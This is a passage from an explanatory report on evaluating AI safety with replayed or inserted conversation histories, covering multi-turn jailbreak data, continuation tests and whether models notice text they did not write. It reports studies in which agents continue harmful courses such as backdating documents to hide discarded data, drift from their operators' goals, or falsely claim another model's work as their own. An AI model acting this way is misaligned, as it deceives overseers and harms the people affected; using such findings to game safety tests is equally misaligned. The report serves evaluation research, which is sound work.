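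In this simple case, knowing that 19 recordings are missing would be enough to correct the failure rate, since 8.9% × 0.81 is 7.2%. But missing recordings may also contain failures that happen in other ways. If the tested model also revealed the answer 5% of the time after withholding a hint, its true failure rate would be 11.75%. The extra 4.55 points would come from histories that the tester had thrown away, so no weighting of the remaining recordings could recover them. The released Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks data has this problem, and it also omits the assistant's replies, which are needed to calculate the ratios for weighting.

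Even a complete set of recordings may be of little use if the weights are very uneven. The average weight is always 1, so the mean squared weight measures how uneven they are. In the example, it is 0.9 × (0.3 ÷ 0.9)² + 0.1 × (0.7 ÷ 0.1)² = 0.1 + 4.9 = 5 for one turn. Each further turn multiplies it by 5, so it reaches 25 after two turns and 3,125 after five. As a rule of thumb, dividing the number of recordings by the mean squared weight gives the equivalent number of live conversations, so 3,125 recordings with five preparatory turns are equivalent to about one live conversation.

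The largest weights do not affect the estimate in this example, because they belong to recordings in which the recorded model withheld a hint, and the tested model never fails after those. They are a problem when the two models swap roles and the recorded model is the cautious one. Suppose that the attack needs five hints and the tester has 200 recordings. A recording contains all five hints with probability 0.3⁵, or about one in 400, and has a weight of 3⁵ = 243. The true failure rate is 47%, but there is a 61% chance that none of the 200 recordings contains all five hints, in which case the estimate is 0%. If exactly one does and the tested model fails on it, the estimate is 243 ÷ 200, or about 122%.

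The problem is worse with real replies, because two models almost never write exactly the same text, so the tester has to compare probabilities for every token of every reply. Even a mean squared ratio of 1.01 per token would grow to about 20 over one reply of 300 tokens and about three million over five such replies. Grouping replies by what they do, such as giving a hint or withholding it, avoids this. But the tester then has to assume that the wording doesn't matter and run the tested model live to find out how often it gives a hint.

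### How far apart the two rates can be

A tester who can't use weights can at least bound the error. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound while studying models trained on recorded conversations, and that bound applies to any two models.

Let εᵢ be the difference between the two models' replies at turn *i*: for each possible reply, take the absolute difference between the two probabilities, add these up, and average over the histories that the recorded model produces. Let Δₜ be the corresponding difference between the two models' histories at turn *t*. Both models start from the same place, so Δ₀ = 0. Each turn can add at most its own difference, so Δₜ₊₁ ≤ Δₜ + εₜ. A user who follows the same strategy with both models can't add any more. Adding up the turns gives:

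Δₜ ≤ ε₀ + ε₁ + … + εₜ₋₁

A failure rate lies between 0 and 1, so the replay rate and the own-history rate can differ by at most half of Δₜ.

Suppose the recorded model gives each hint with probability 0.9 and the tested model with probability 0.85. Their probabilities of giving the hint differ by 0.05, and so do their probabilities of withholding it, for a total difference of 0.1 per turn. After two turns, the two failure rates can differ by at most 10 percentage points, and they actually differ by 7 (64.8% against 57.8%). After five turns, the limit is 25 points. With the original probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the difference is 1.2 per turn and the limit after two turns is 120 points, which is uninformative because two rates can't differ by more than 100 points. The bound is therefore useful only when the two models behave similarly.

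It can also mislead a tester who has kept only the recordings of successes. The assistant always gives the hint in those recordings, so the relevant comparison is between 1 and 0.85, and the difference per turn is 0.3 rather than 0.1.

If the test adds up scores from every turn, a difference at an early turn can affect all the later scores. With the same difference ε at every turn, Wang and colleagues' limit on the error in the total score is proportional to 15ε for five turns and 55ε for ten, so doubling the length almost quadruples it. They derive a matching limit for simulated users, since a simulator that differs slightly from real people at each turn can also lead the conversation further from a real one. Live testing with a simulated user removes the error due to the recorded model, but it can introduce error from the simulator.

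### The same mismatch in training

Researchers knew of this problem from training language models long before they tested chatbots over several turns. In teacher forcing, a standard training method, the model learns to predict each word of a text from the correct words before it. When it later generates text, it has to continue from its own words, including any mistakes. *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) defines this mismatch as exposure bias, since the model is never exposed to its own errors during training. A full replay in effect uses teacher forcing in a test, because the model continues from a recorded history instead of its own earlier replies.

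An early remedy had the same problem as scripted user lines, which stay fixed even when the model's replies change. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) describes a method that sometimes feeds the model its own words during training but always takes the target from the original text. Suppose the original is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk". The next target is still the fifth word of the original, so the model learns to write "walk" twice.

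*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the best-known analysis, which comes from robotics. It studies programs that learn a task by copying an expert. Suppose such a program makes a mistake with probability ε at each step in situations the expert reached. If it stayed in those situations, it would make *T*ε mistakes on average over *T* steps. But its first mistake may put it in a situation the expert never reached, where it may keep making mistakes, so the expected total can be as high as *T*²ε. With an error rate of 1% and ten steps, that is one mistake per run instead of 0.1.

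One test of this used a racing game with a track that floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. A program trained only on a human expert's laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were all similar and contained few examples of recovering from an error. The alternative, called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), lets the program drive, records what the expert would have done in each situation the program reaches, adds this to the training data and trains again. After 15 rounds, the kart no longer fell off. In a Super Mario game, the program trained only on the expert's play often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped from further back and never showed how to get out of that position.

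Mistakes don't always accumulate in this way. Ross and colleagues show that the total grows at most in proportion to *T* if the program's error rate is ε in the situations it reaches itself, which is what DAgger trains for, and the expert could recover from any single mistake within a few steps. Training only on the expert's own runs doesn't guarantee this. In a handwriting task, where the only input that depended on the program's earlier output was the previous letter, DAgger raised accuracy from 83.6% to just 85.5%. Researchers disagree about how much exposure bias matters for language models. *Flipped Classroom* (2022) cites an experiment by He and colleagues (2019), who compared text generation with and without the bias and found it less serious than generally believed. *Generalization in Generation* (2019) treats exposure bias as a question of generalisation, meaning how well a model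 copes with contexts unlike its training data.

These findings concern how well a model performs after its own mistakes, and they don't establish how accurate a replay test is. A model could cope with every history and still get a misleading score. In the riddle example, the tested model never becomes confused, and its replay score is wrong only because it seldom gives the hints.

### When researchers replaced the recorded answers

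*Ditch the Gold Standard* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect on a whole benchmark, QuAC, a collection of conversations in which one person asks about a passage they can't see and another answers from it. In the usual test, a full replay, the model receives the human questions and the correct human answers up to some point, then answers the next question. It is scored on how many words its answer shares with the human one.

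The researchers asked people to talk to four question-answering models about 100 of the passages. Each person asked between 8 and 12 questions, then saw the passage and marked the answers, and two others checked the marking. This produced 1,446 conversations and 15,059 question-answer pairs. The researchers also ran an automatic test that used the original questions but the model's own earlier answers, which this report calls a scripted-user test.

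| Test | BERT | GraphFlow | HAM | ExCorD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full replay, correct answers as history | 63.2 | 64.9 | 65.4 | 67.7 |
| Scripted user, own answers as history | 54.6 | 49.6 | 57.2 | 61.2 |
| Scripted user, rewritten questions | 54.5 | 48.2 | 57.3 | 61.9 |
| People, live | 82.6 | 81.0 | 87.8 | 87.9 |

The first three rows give word-overlap scores and the last gives the percentage of answers that people judged correct, so only the models' rankings can be compared across all four. GraphFlow beats BERT in the full replay but comes last in the other three tests. ExCorD leads HAM by 2.3 points in the replay, but people found the two equally good.

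The live result alone is weak evidence that the history changed the ranking, because BERT led GraphFlow by only 1.6 points and people asked the models different questions. About 21% of the questions they asked GraphFlow had no answer in the passage, compared with 33% to 35% for the other models. The scripted test is stronger evidence because it keeps the original questions. With their own answers as history, GraphFlow lost 15.3 points and BERT lost 8.6, which was enough to reverse their ranking. Much of GraphFlow's loss seems to come from failing to identify unanswerable questions. It identified 59% of them with the correct history and 33% with its own answers.

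Li and colleagues read 100 conversations with ExCorD and found that using the model's own answers had also made 23% of the recorded questions unsuitable. In 44% of these, a word such as "it" had lost its meaning. For example, one recorded user asked for a band's first song, learned the title and then asked, "How did it fare?" The model had said that it couldn't answer the first question, so "it" had no song to refer to. Another 39% didn't fit the conversation for some other reason, and for the remaining 17% the correct answer had changed.

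To repair the largest group, the researchers used a program that works out what pronouns and similar phrases refer to. They ran it on each question twice, once with the correct history and once with the model's own. If the results differed, they replaced the unclear phrase with the name it originally stood for, so "it" became the title of the song. In a manual check of 100 conversations, 72% of the questions the program flagged were unsuitable, and it flagged 72% of all the unsuitable questions.

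The rewriting helped a little. For most pairs of models, the rewritten test agreed with people about which model was better on a given passage more often than the other automatic tests did, but agreement stayed below 70% for every pair. The researchers also tried questions that people had rewritten to make sense without context. Surprisingly, these usually agreed less well with the live results, seemingly because they were longer and added information.

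These models could only copy an answer from a passage or say that there wasn't one, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current chat models. The repair is also better suited to factual questions than to attacks. Putting a missing name back into a question restores its meaning, but in a safety test it may also give the model information that the attacker was supposed to get from an earlier reply.

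### Correct recorded turns and later scores

All four models scored higher with correct answers in their history. Alkhouli and colleagues warn of the same effect in *CONFETTI*. Correct earlier turns serve as worked examples and can also show the model which functions must come before others, causing "an artificial inflation in model performance for later turns". The improvement they saw in one model, Llama 3.1 405B, is weak evidence of this because only 25 test cases had more than ten user turns.

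*CONFETTI*'s scoring of linked function calls has the same limitation. For example, to find out how many days of holiday an employee has left, a model may first have to look up the employee's number. *CONFETTI* scores each call as if all the earlier ones had been correct, then multiplies the scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest on chains of two calls, at 21.5%. In a live run, a wrong employee number would go straight into the second call, and the benchmark doesn't test whether the model would notice the error and recover.

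In a safety test, a recorded history from a careful model could inflate the tested model's later scores by giving it examples of how to decline. In *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026) varied the quality of recorded histories directly, though for role-playing rather than safety. They took five long conversations between people and fictional characters and wrote a better and a worse version of the character's side, keeping the user's lines and the plot the same. Four models then continued each version. The better histories raised their average score by about 0.21 on a five-point scale, and the worse ones lowered it by about 0.13. These figures are rough because they come from only five conversations.

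A shift like this would matter less if it affected all models equally. *TurnWise* (2026), which compares models' performance in single-turn and multi-turn conversations, reports that earlier replies from a weaker model changed the scores but usually not the ranking. That is some reassurance for developers who use a replay only to compare models. However, replacing one supplied history with another doesn't show what happens when each model has to continue from its own replies, which is the change that put GraphFlow behind BERT in the QuAC test.

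## How does a model behave after replies it did not write?

When a model's side of a conversation already contains harmful help, the model may keep helping or return to its usual refusals. A continuation test measures which happens. The tester gives the model a conversation or task log that has already gone wrong, and a judge records what the model does next.

Consistency pressure is a model's tendency to keep complying because the conversation history shows it complying earlier. To measure it, a tester needs two failure rates for the same final request, one after a compliant history and one after a neutral history or none. If a model fails 30% of the time after a compliant history and 28% of the time without one, nearly all its failures have some other cause.

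### Evidence for consistency pressure

Models often become less safe over a long attack, but their own earlier replies may not be the cause. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), the share of safe replies from a Llama model fell from nearly 100% in the opening turns to about 45% at depth 11 of one conversation tree. In conversations that ran to depth 101, the replies kept getting less safe even though the generated user messages generally became safer. The paper suggests that once a model starts to accommodate a harmful aim, its earlier replies make further compliance more likely. The results fit this explanation, but the user's earlier harmful messages also stay in the conversation and could have the same effect.

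Experiments that change only the assistant's side of the conversation give better evidence. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) planted errors in models' earlier answers during a long task. The more errors the history contained, the more new ones the models made, and larger models were no less affected. In safety testing, *CHASE* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that histories in which a weaker model complied can raise a stronger model's failure rate.

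These effects may come more from copying than from consistency, because models also repeat the user's mistakes. *Pigeonholing* (2026) put wrong answers to hard multiple-choice science questions into the conversation, either as the assistant's earlier answers or as the user's suggestions. More than 75% of the seven tested models' wrong answers matched one already in the conversation. Each question has four options, so a model that picked randomly among the three wrong ones would match a single planted answer about a third of the time.

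A mistake can still affect a model that has recognised it. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), models read a wrong solution to a puzzle about making 24 from four numbers. Even when GPT-OSS-20B correctly judged the solution to be wrong, it did much worse than when it hadn't seen a wrong solution. Nvidia's Nemotron models partly recovered and sometimes even did better.

### The pull back to usual behaviour

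A model can also ignore or reject the inserted text and answer as it normally would. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) examines 596 continuations in which models did this. In some, the model gave its normal answer without comment, which the paper calls silent drift. In others, it interrupted itself with a word such as "wait" and changed direction, or disowned the earlier text. When the inserted text was a past assistant turn, silent drift was the most common response.

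This makes replay results harder to interpret. If a model returns to its usual behaviour without comment, the judge sees an ordinary refusal and can't tell whether the model rejected the earlier replies or ignored them.

### Harmful actions in an agent's log

*History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) tested whether models continue a harmful course of action or turn back. Each of the 100 scenarios lists three harmful actions already taken and offers four next steps: own up and stop, pause and ask for a review, continue, or do something worse. In one scenario, a student has joined a chat to get leaked exam material, paid for it and used it to plan their revision. A classmate now asks whether the student will keep using it.

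Seventeen models each made one choice per scenario under two system prompts, with reasoning turned off where the provider allowed it. The neutral prompt simply told the model to choose an action. The other prompt added a sentence requiring its behaviour to stay consistent with the strategy in the history. The results for nine of the models show the range:

| Model | Harmful choices, neutral prompt | Harmful choices, with added sentence |
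|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 91% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 4% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 76% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48% | 98% |
| Qwen 3.6 Flash | 13% | 55% |

Under the neutral prompt, the larger Claude and GPT-5 models chose no harmful action in any of the 100 scenarios, even though the log already contained three. This result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. With the added sentence, the same models almost always chose a harmful action, and many chose one more serious than those in the log. In one scenario, where a graduate student had discarded inconvenient survey data, thirteen models chose a harmful action, and nine of them chose to backdate a document so that the exclusions would look planned.

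Rodríguez Salgado ran two controls. The first reordered the four options for five of the models. This changed the rates by at most 7 percentage points when the prompt included the added sentence. Under the neutral prompt, however, it lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's rate from 76% to 47%, so the original figure was partly due to the order of the options. The second control kept the added sentence but replaced the harmful log with a safe one. No model then chose a harmful action more than 8% of the time, so the sentence has a large effect only when the history is harmful.

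Very little of that history was enough to change how some models behaved. With the added sentence, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview went from 4% after a safe log to 100% after a log with one harmful action. GPT-5.5 stayed at 3% or below with one harmful action and reached 76% with two, although the paper's abstract says it resisted until the third.

The high rates are hard to attribute to consistency pressure because the system prompt told the models to follow the earlier strategy. A model that complied may have been obeying the developer and using the log only to see what to do. This could also explain why small models such as GPT-5.4 nano changed so little, since they may follow such an instruction less reliably. Rodríguez Salgado suggests instead that more capable models are better at extending a pattern. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

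The neutral prompt tests continuation more cleanly, but Rodríguez Salgado didn't run it with a safe log for comparison. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's 76% might therefore come from the harmful log or from a general preference for the harmful options. The model chose a harmful option only 4% of the time after a safe log, which suggests that the log mattered, although he calls the result an unconditional bias. But those safe-log runs included the added sentence, which would have favoured the safe options.

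The rates also seem less stable than they look in the table. When Rodríguez Salgado varied the number of harmful actions, one condition repeated the earlier combination of three harmful actions and the added sentence. Opus 4.7 scored about 70% in that condition instead of 91%, and GPT-5.4 mini scored 5% instead of 22%. The log also appeared as text in the user's message rather than as the models' own assistant turns, so we can't tell from this experiment whether assistant turns would have made the effect stronger.

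### Taking over from a weaker model

The test in Menon, Saebo and colleagues' *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) does include a fresh-start baseline. An agent manages a simulated stock portfolio. Its system prompt tells it to maximise profit, while messages from stakeholders press it to reduce emissions instead. The researchers took a 30-step run in which GPT-4o-mini had given in to this pressure, then had other models continue it for ten steps. They measured how far each model had moved away from the profit goal:

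Drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in profit-goal stocks − money in opposing stocks) ÷ total budget

A score of 0 means the whole budget serves the profit goal, and a score of 1 means the whole budget works against it. Uninvested money counts as 0.5.

All the models except GPT-4o-mini showed zero or near-zero drift for 30 steps when they started from scratch. After taking over the run that had already drifted, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. Models that reasoned before acting resisted drift better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the profit goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it.

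Some of this drift came from the portfolio rather than the text. The new model inherited GPT-4o-mini's shares as well as its messages, so it had to sell shares to bring the score down. In a related experiment, several models put all their new money into profitable stocks but kept the stocks they already held, which Menon and colleagues count as drift. GPT-5-mini recovered reliably only when the system prompt explicitly required it to use the whole budget, including shares it already held. A model may therefore continue the drift partly because it has misunderstood the task.

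The researchers also tested models on their own history. Each model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers changed the goal in its system prompt to low emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning kept pursuing profit, while the GPT and Gemini models and Sonnet with reasoning switched. Menon and colleagues had suspected that a model's own messages would influence it more than another model's, but they didn't run this test with another model's messages for comparison.

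The effect was weaker in a second simulation, in which the agent orders the queue in an emergency room. Most models recovered fully after taking over from GPT-4o-mini. The system prompt tells the agent to put insured patients first, and the agent counts as drifting if it puts the sickest first instead. The score therefore measures disobedience that many people would consider the better choice.

Reasoning seems to help models recover, though not always. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were no longer affected by planted errors, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The *History Anchors* rates should therefore be read with caution, because Rodríguez Salgado turned reasoning off where he could, and many agents now run with reasoning on.

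### Changing the replies but not the user's lines

An earlier reply can also improve the final score. When Li and colleagues neutralised single replies in their 237 conversations, the score fell at 10.8% of positions, improved at 31.5% and stayed the same at 57.6%. None of the tasks was a safety test, so these percentages don't show how often a compliant reply leads to further compliance.

The share of helpful replies is probably higher than 10.8%. For the four pass-or-fail tasks, Li and colleagues chose only conversations that had already failed, so replacing a reply couldn't lower the score further. All the negative effects must have come from the other 80 conversations, where about a third of positions would show one.

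The researchers also replaced all the earlier replies at once in a broader set of conversations, and the effects were again mixed. Among 1,924 pass-or-fail cases, half of the 595 failures became passes and 15% of the 1,329 passes became failures, so the pass rate rose from 69% to 75%. The normalised score rose by 0.223 for function calls and fell by 0.133 for code, perhaps because later code builds on earlier code. DeepSeek V3.2 did worse overall without its earlier replies, while the other four models did better. Some of these changes are noise. When the researchers repeated 60 of the strongest single-reply edits, only 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs.

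Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, come closer to testing whether authorship matters. They took 350 real conversations, also without a safety focus, and compared answers based on the full history with answers based on the user's lines alone. The full history contained either the original chatbot's replies or the tested model's own. For GPT-OSS-20B and a small DeepSeek model, the full history improved answers when it contained the original chatbot's replies and worsened them when it contained the tested model's own. The improvement was small, and elsewhere in the paper Huang and colleagues describe it as roughly a tie. The original replies came from larger commercial models, so they may have been better. Some of the fixed user lines may also not have fitted the tested model's replies.

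Huang and colleagues also looked for mistakes that GPT-5.2 had carried over from earlier replies, such as a false fact or a setting copied from old code. They found such mistakes in 14.3% of 729 replies. In 96 of these cases, they replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, and all 96 mistakes disappeared. This rules out length as the cause, but is unsurprising because the unrelated text contained no mistake to carry over. In one of these runs, GPT-5.2 apologised for its earlier "unrelated garbage text", apparently treating the inserted text as its own.

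### Editing the log of an agent that can act

An agent's actions can also change files or databases, and those changes remain even if a tester rewrites the log. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) froze 319 tasks after an agent entered a wrong value, such as the wrong meal in a weekly plan. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each continued from that point for up to 24 steps. The researchers then measured what share of the next two or three entries needing attention, usually including the wrong one, were correct at the end.

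A user message that pointed out the error and gave the correct value raised this share to 66%, compared with 51% for an uninformative message of the same length. In another version, the researchers rewrote the log so that the earlier agent appeared to have entered the correct value. The share then fell from 50% to 44%, though it should have risen if models simply copied what they saw. The new model may have treated the step as finished and left it alone, but Pakhomov and colleagues can't rule out that models give more weight to a user's message.

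Researchers found a similar result on a second benchmark, where they compared a log entry reporting that an action had succeeded with one reporting that it had failed. When the action hadn't taken effect, the success message lowered the share of completed tasks from 45% to 28%. When the action had taken effect, the success message raised the share from 38% to 49%. A tester who edits a recorded log can therefore make a model look worse at recovering than it is, unless the files and databases match the edited log.

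### What a continuation test can answer

A continuation test estimates how likely a model is to recover from a bad state, but testers define recovery differently. In the RogueHandoff test, from *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), an agent receives an unsafe task in progress with the instruction "Continue", and it counts as recovering only if it stops before making a prohibited change. BackBench, from *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026), has 50 scenarios in which the harm has already happened and the agent has to repair it. A model that is good at stopping could still be poor at repairing harm.

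Like other replays, these tests don't measure how often a model would reach the bad state by itself, so they can rank two models in the opposite order from their failure rates in use. Suppose model A continues the bad behavior after 40% of bad histories but creates such a history in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, so it fails this way in 0.04% of conversations. Model B continues after 10% of bad histories but creates one in every ten conversations, so it fails in 1%. Model B therefore fails 25 times as often in use, even though model A looks four times worse in the continuation test.

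A fresh-start baseline shows how often a model drifts on its own only if it includes enough runs. Menon and colleagues ran each model ten times in the stock-trading simulation. If a model never drifts in ten runs, its true chance of drifting could still be as high as 26%. Ten runs are enough to show that taking over a bad run made a large difference to some models, but not that those models rarely drift on their own.

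In some systems, the bad history really does come from another model, as when one agent passes a half-finished job to another or a person switches models mid-chat. How often the second model continues the bad behavior is then directly relevant, even if it would never have created such a history itself. To estimate how often handovers go wrong, a tester would need a representative sample of the first model's logs. Menon and colleagues used one log, chosen because GPT-4o-mini had drifted in it, so their result describes what happens after a bad handover.

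A low continuation rate is also ambiguous when the tester has presented another model's replies as the tested model's own. The tested model may be good at recovering from its own mistakes, or it may have detected that another model wrote the replies.

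## Can a model tell that the history is not its own?

Some models can, though they rarely mention it unless asked. Researchers call this ability prefill awareness. It differs from recognising that the whole conversation is a test.

The fullest evidence comes from *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, published in June 2026 by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Constellation, a centre for AI safety research. They measure detection, which means that the model, when asked afterwards, correctly reports that some of its earlier text was inserted. They also measure resistance, which means that the model's final answer departs from the position in the inserted text, whether or not it reports an insertion.

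### Questions with nothing to refuse

A model that stops halfway through a plan to steal data may have noticed that it didn't write the first half, or it may just be refusing to steal data. To separate recognition from refusal, the researchers asked models to make harmless choices, such as between indie games and blockbuster games. GPT-5 wrote 3,000 of these questions, and 1,527 were left after the researchers removed duplicates. Each model answered every question in seven wordings. For each model, they kept only the questions on which it chose the same option all seven times, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5.

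They then inserted text in one of three places:

- **Reasoning:** the model receives the start of a train of thought, cut off mid-sentence, and continues it.
- **Start of the reply:** the model receives about the first 25 words of an answer, also cut off mid-sentence.
- **Past turn:** the model receives a complete earlier reply, and the user then asks for one final answer.

Inserting text into a past turn is closest to a full replay. The inserted text argued either for the model's usual choice or against it. After the model replied, the researchers asked whether any of its earlier text had been inserted, and it had to answer "me" or "not me" immediately. They asked the same question about genuine replies to count false alarms.

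Opus 4.5 raised none, but it also missed most of the insertions that opposed its preference:

| Insertion | Detected | Detected, but followed anyway | Resisted without detecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the reply | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Past turn | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Across the eight models in this part of the study, the correlation between detection accuracy and resistance was only 0.08. When the researchers supplied the start of a reply, Opus 4.5 usually went along with it, even in the cases it later flagged. When they supplied a past turn instead, it was much more likely to change its answer without flagging anything. Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected far more than Opus 4.5 (89% of reasoning insertions and 66% of reply openings), while four of the models, including DeepSeek V3, detected almost none.

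Opus 4.5 detected many more insertions when the researchers let it reason before answering, or described how insertions work and what to look for. Under the strongest of these prompts, it caught 95% of the reasoning insertions. For past turns, balanced accuracy rose from near chance to about 70%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of inserted texts that the model flags and the share of genuine texts that it claims as its own, so guessing scores 50%. If there were still no false alarms, 70% would mean that Opus 4.5 caught about 40% of inserted past turns.

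The 95% figure is weak evidence about replays, because those insertions were easy to spot. Opus 4.5's interface didn't let the researchers write into its private reasoning, so they put the text in the visible reply, after a tag that marks the start of reasoning. Opus 4.5 rarely writes such a tag when answering a casual question. In 97% of the reasoning insertions that it flagged and explained, it cited an odd structure of this kind.

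### What gives an insertion away

The Claude models detect inserted text mainly by its style. The headline detection rates of 9% to 35% are for text that Opus 4.5 wrote itself, when instructed to argue for the option it didn't prefer. When other models reworded the text without changing the argument, the odds that Opus 4.5 would detect it (the chance of detecting an insertion divided by the chance of missing it) rose almost fivefold. That would raise detection of past turns from 9% to around 30%. This conversion is rough because the study's estimate pools all three kinds of insertion, but 30% is probably a better guide to replays than 9%, since a replay normally uses another model's text.

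Insertions closer to the model's normal style were detected less often. When the researchers showed Opus 4.5 five of its own ordinary answers as examples for writing the insertions, detection fell from 34%, 35% and 9% to 6%, 0% and 0%. So the model seems to compare the text with how it usually writes, which doesn't require a record of what it actually wrote.

Every model resisted inserted text much more when it opposed the model's usual choice than when it supported that choice, but having another model reword the text made little difference to resistance. Gemini 3 Flash was an exception on detection, since a contrary preference helped it detect insertions and a foreign style did not.

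In half the past turns that Opus 4.5 flagged and explained, it cited a contradiction within the conversation, usually between the inserted reply and its own final answer. The detection question came after that answer, so a model that had just reversed its position had an extra clue. In those cases, resistance may have led to detection rather than the other way round, though a model's stated reasons aren't always its real ones.

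Longer and more realistic transcripts contain other cues, some of which have nothing to do with authorship. The researchers collected transcripts of coding tasks and everyday chats from six models, then asked models whether they had written them. With the basic wording of the question, Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 80% on the coding tasks and 52% on the chats. GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern, with 41% on the coding tasks and 74% on the chats. When the researchers invited Opus 4.5 to reason first, its accuracy on coding fell to 52%, although the same invitation had helped with the preference questions.

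Some models seemed to judge authorship by whether the work had succeeded. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim a coding transcript as their own if the solution had worked. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had fixed a bug and run the tests, but Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed the work and said, "I remember the whole thinking process." A model could therefore disown transcripts at a different rate in a replay test built from successful attacks or failed tasks than in one built from ordinary transcripts, even if the same model wrote both sets.

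The test software also left clues. When Inspect, the Institute's open-source evaluation program, reloaded saved conversations with GPT-5.2, it added a tag containing an identification code to the end of the assistant's messages. People reading the transcript in Inspect couldn't see the tag, but the next model received it. Opus 4.5 sometimes cited the tag as evidence that it hadn't written the messages. In chats, its "attribution rate", presumably the share of transcripts that it disowned, was 34% with the tags and 10% without them. In coding tasks, the rate was slightly lower with the tags, but that could be chance, since each condition had only 47 transcripts. A tester has to read the raw requests sent to the model to find artefacts like this.

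### The 88% figure

The result most relevant to safety comes from 500 synthetic transcripts in which an AI agent does something seriously wrong, such as sabotaging research or accessing data without permission. The researchers cut off each transcript somewhere in its last quarter, had a model write the next message, and then asked the model whether it had written the earlier ones. Opus 4.5 answered no for 88% of the transcripts.

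The 88% figure has no control, and a model that disowned all misconduct, including its own, would get a high score without recognising anything. To measure how much of the 88% is recognition, the researchers would need to ask Opus 4.5 about serious misconduct it had really committed. Such transcripts are hard to obtain because the model seldom behaves that way.

The coding transcripts show that a figure like this can be badly misleading. Claude Opus 4.6 answered "not me" to nearly all of them, including most of the successful ones it had written itself. If the researchers had tested it only on other models' transcripts, they would have concluded that it was almost perfect at spotting them.

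### The same conversations for every model

In the coding and chat tests, each model's own transcripts differed in length, format and success, so differences in accuracy between models partly reflect the transcripts. The researchers therefore gave 14 models an identical set of 2,772 items, made by producing 14 versions of each of 198 conversations from two public datasets. Some versions kept every original assistant turn, and the rest replaced one turn with text from another source. The model read each conversation and rated from 0 to 100 how likely a particular turn was to have come from a different source than the others.

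The study scores these ratings by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen replaced turn as more suspicious than a randomly chosen original turn, counting a tie as half. A score of 1 means that the model always rates the replaced turn higher, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The share of insertions the model catches also depends on how high a rating must be to count as a detection, so an AUROC of 0.80 doesn't mean that it catches 80% of them.

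| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.34 |

The two lowest scores are below chance, so those two models tended to rate the original turns as more suspicious than the replacements. Which model had written the replacement made little difference. In one item, the surrounding replies were short and casual, but the replacement was a long, formal list. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the replacement 85 out of 100 and pointed to the change in style, while GPT-4o mini rated it 10.

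None of the tested models had written the original conversations, so this test measures whether a model can spot a turn that doesn't match the others, not whether it can recognise its own text. These scores should concern a tester who replaces one reply in an otherwise genuine conversation. In a full replay, however, all the assistant turns usually come from the same other model, so there may be no mismatched turn to find.

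The researchers also had the models continue each conversation with no hint that anything might be wrong. Only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever mentioned tampering, in fewer than 1% of their continuations. Claude Sonnet 4, which had called the formal list suspicious when asked, continued in the same formal style.

The inserted text could still have affected the model despite that silence. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) measured how confidently models predict the next word when reading different text, using entropy, which is lower when a model concentrates probability on fewer words. Each of five chat models had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's answers to the same questions. The difference grew with size, from about zero in models with 2 billion parameters to between 0.1 and 0.4 nats (a unit of entropy) in models with 70 billion. It was essentially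 absent in a model that hadn't yet had its chat training.

Lower entropy falls far short of identifying who wrote a text. But G. and Lindsey also found that Llama 3.1 70B could report an insertion when asked, apparently by other means. They asked it to think of a food and began its reply with "Haggis is". When they replaced the model's internal record of the question with that of a request to describe haggis, it stopped reporting an insertion. The model therefore seems to compare the reply with what it was going to say. This comparison did not depend on the internal signals that track entropy and surprise, so asking a model whether it wrote something may miss other ways inserted text affects it. The experiments used simple prompts and models well behind current ones, so the size of the effect in a long safety test is unknown.

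### How awareness changes a failure rate

Suppose that a replay test gives a model a history of harmful replies. The model recognises the insertion in a share *d* of the cases and fails at rate *a* in those. In the other cases, it takes the history as its own and fails at rate *b*. The test then reports:

Replay failure rate = *d* × *a* + (1 − *d*) × *b*

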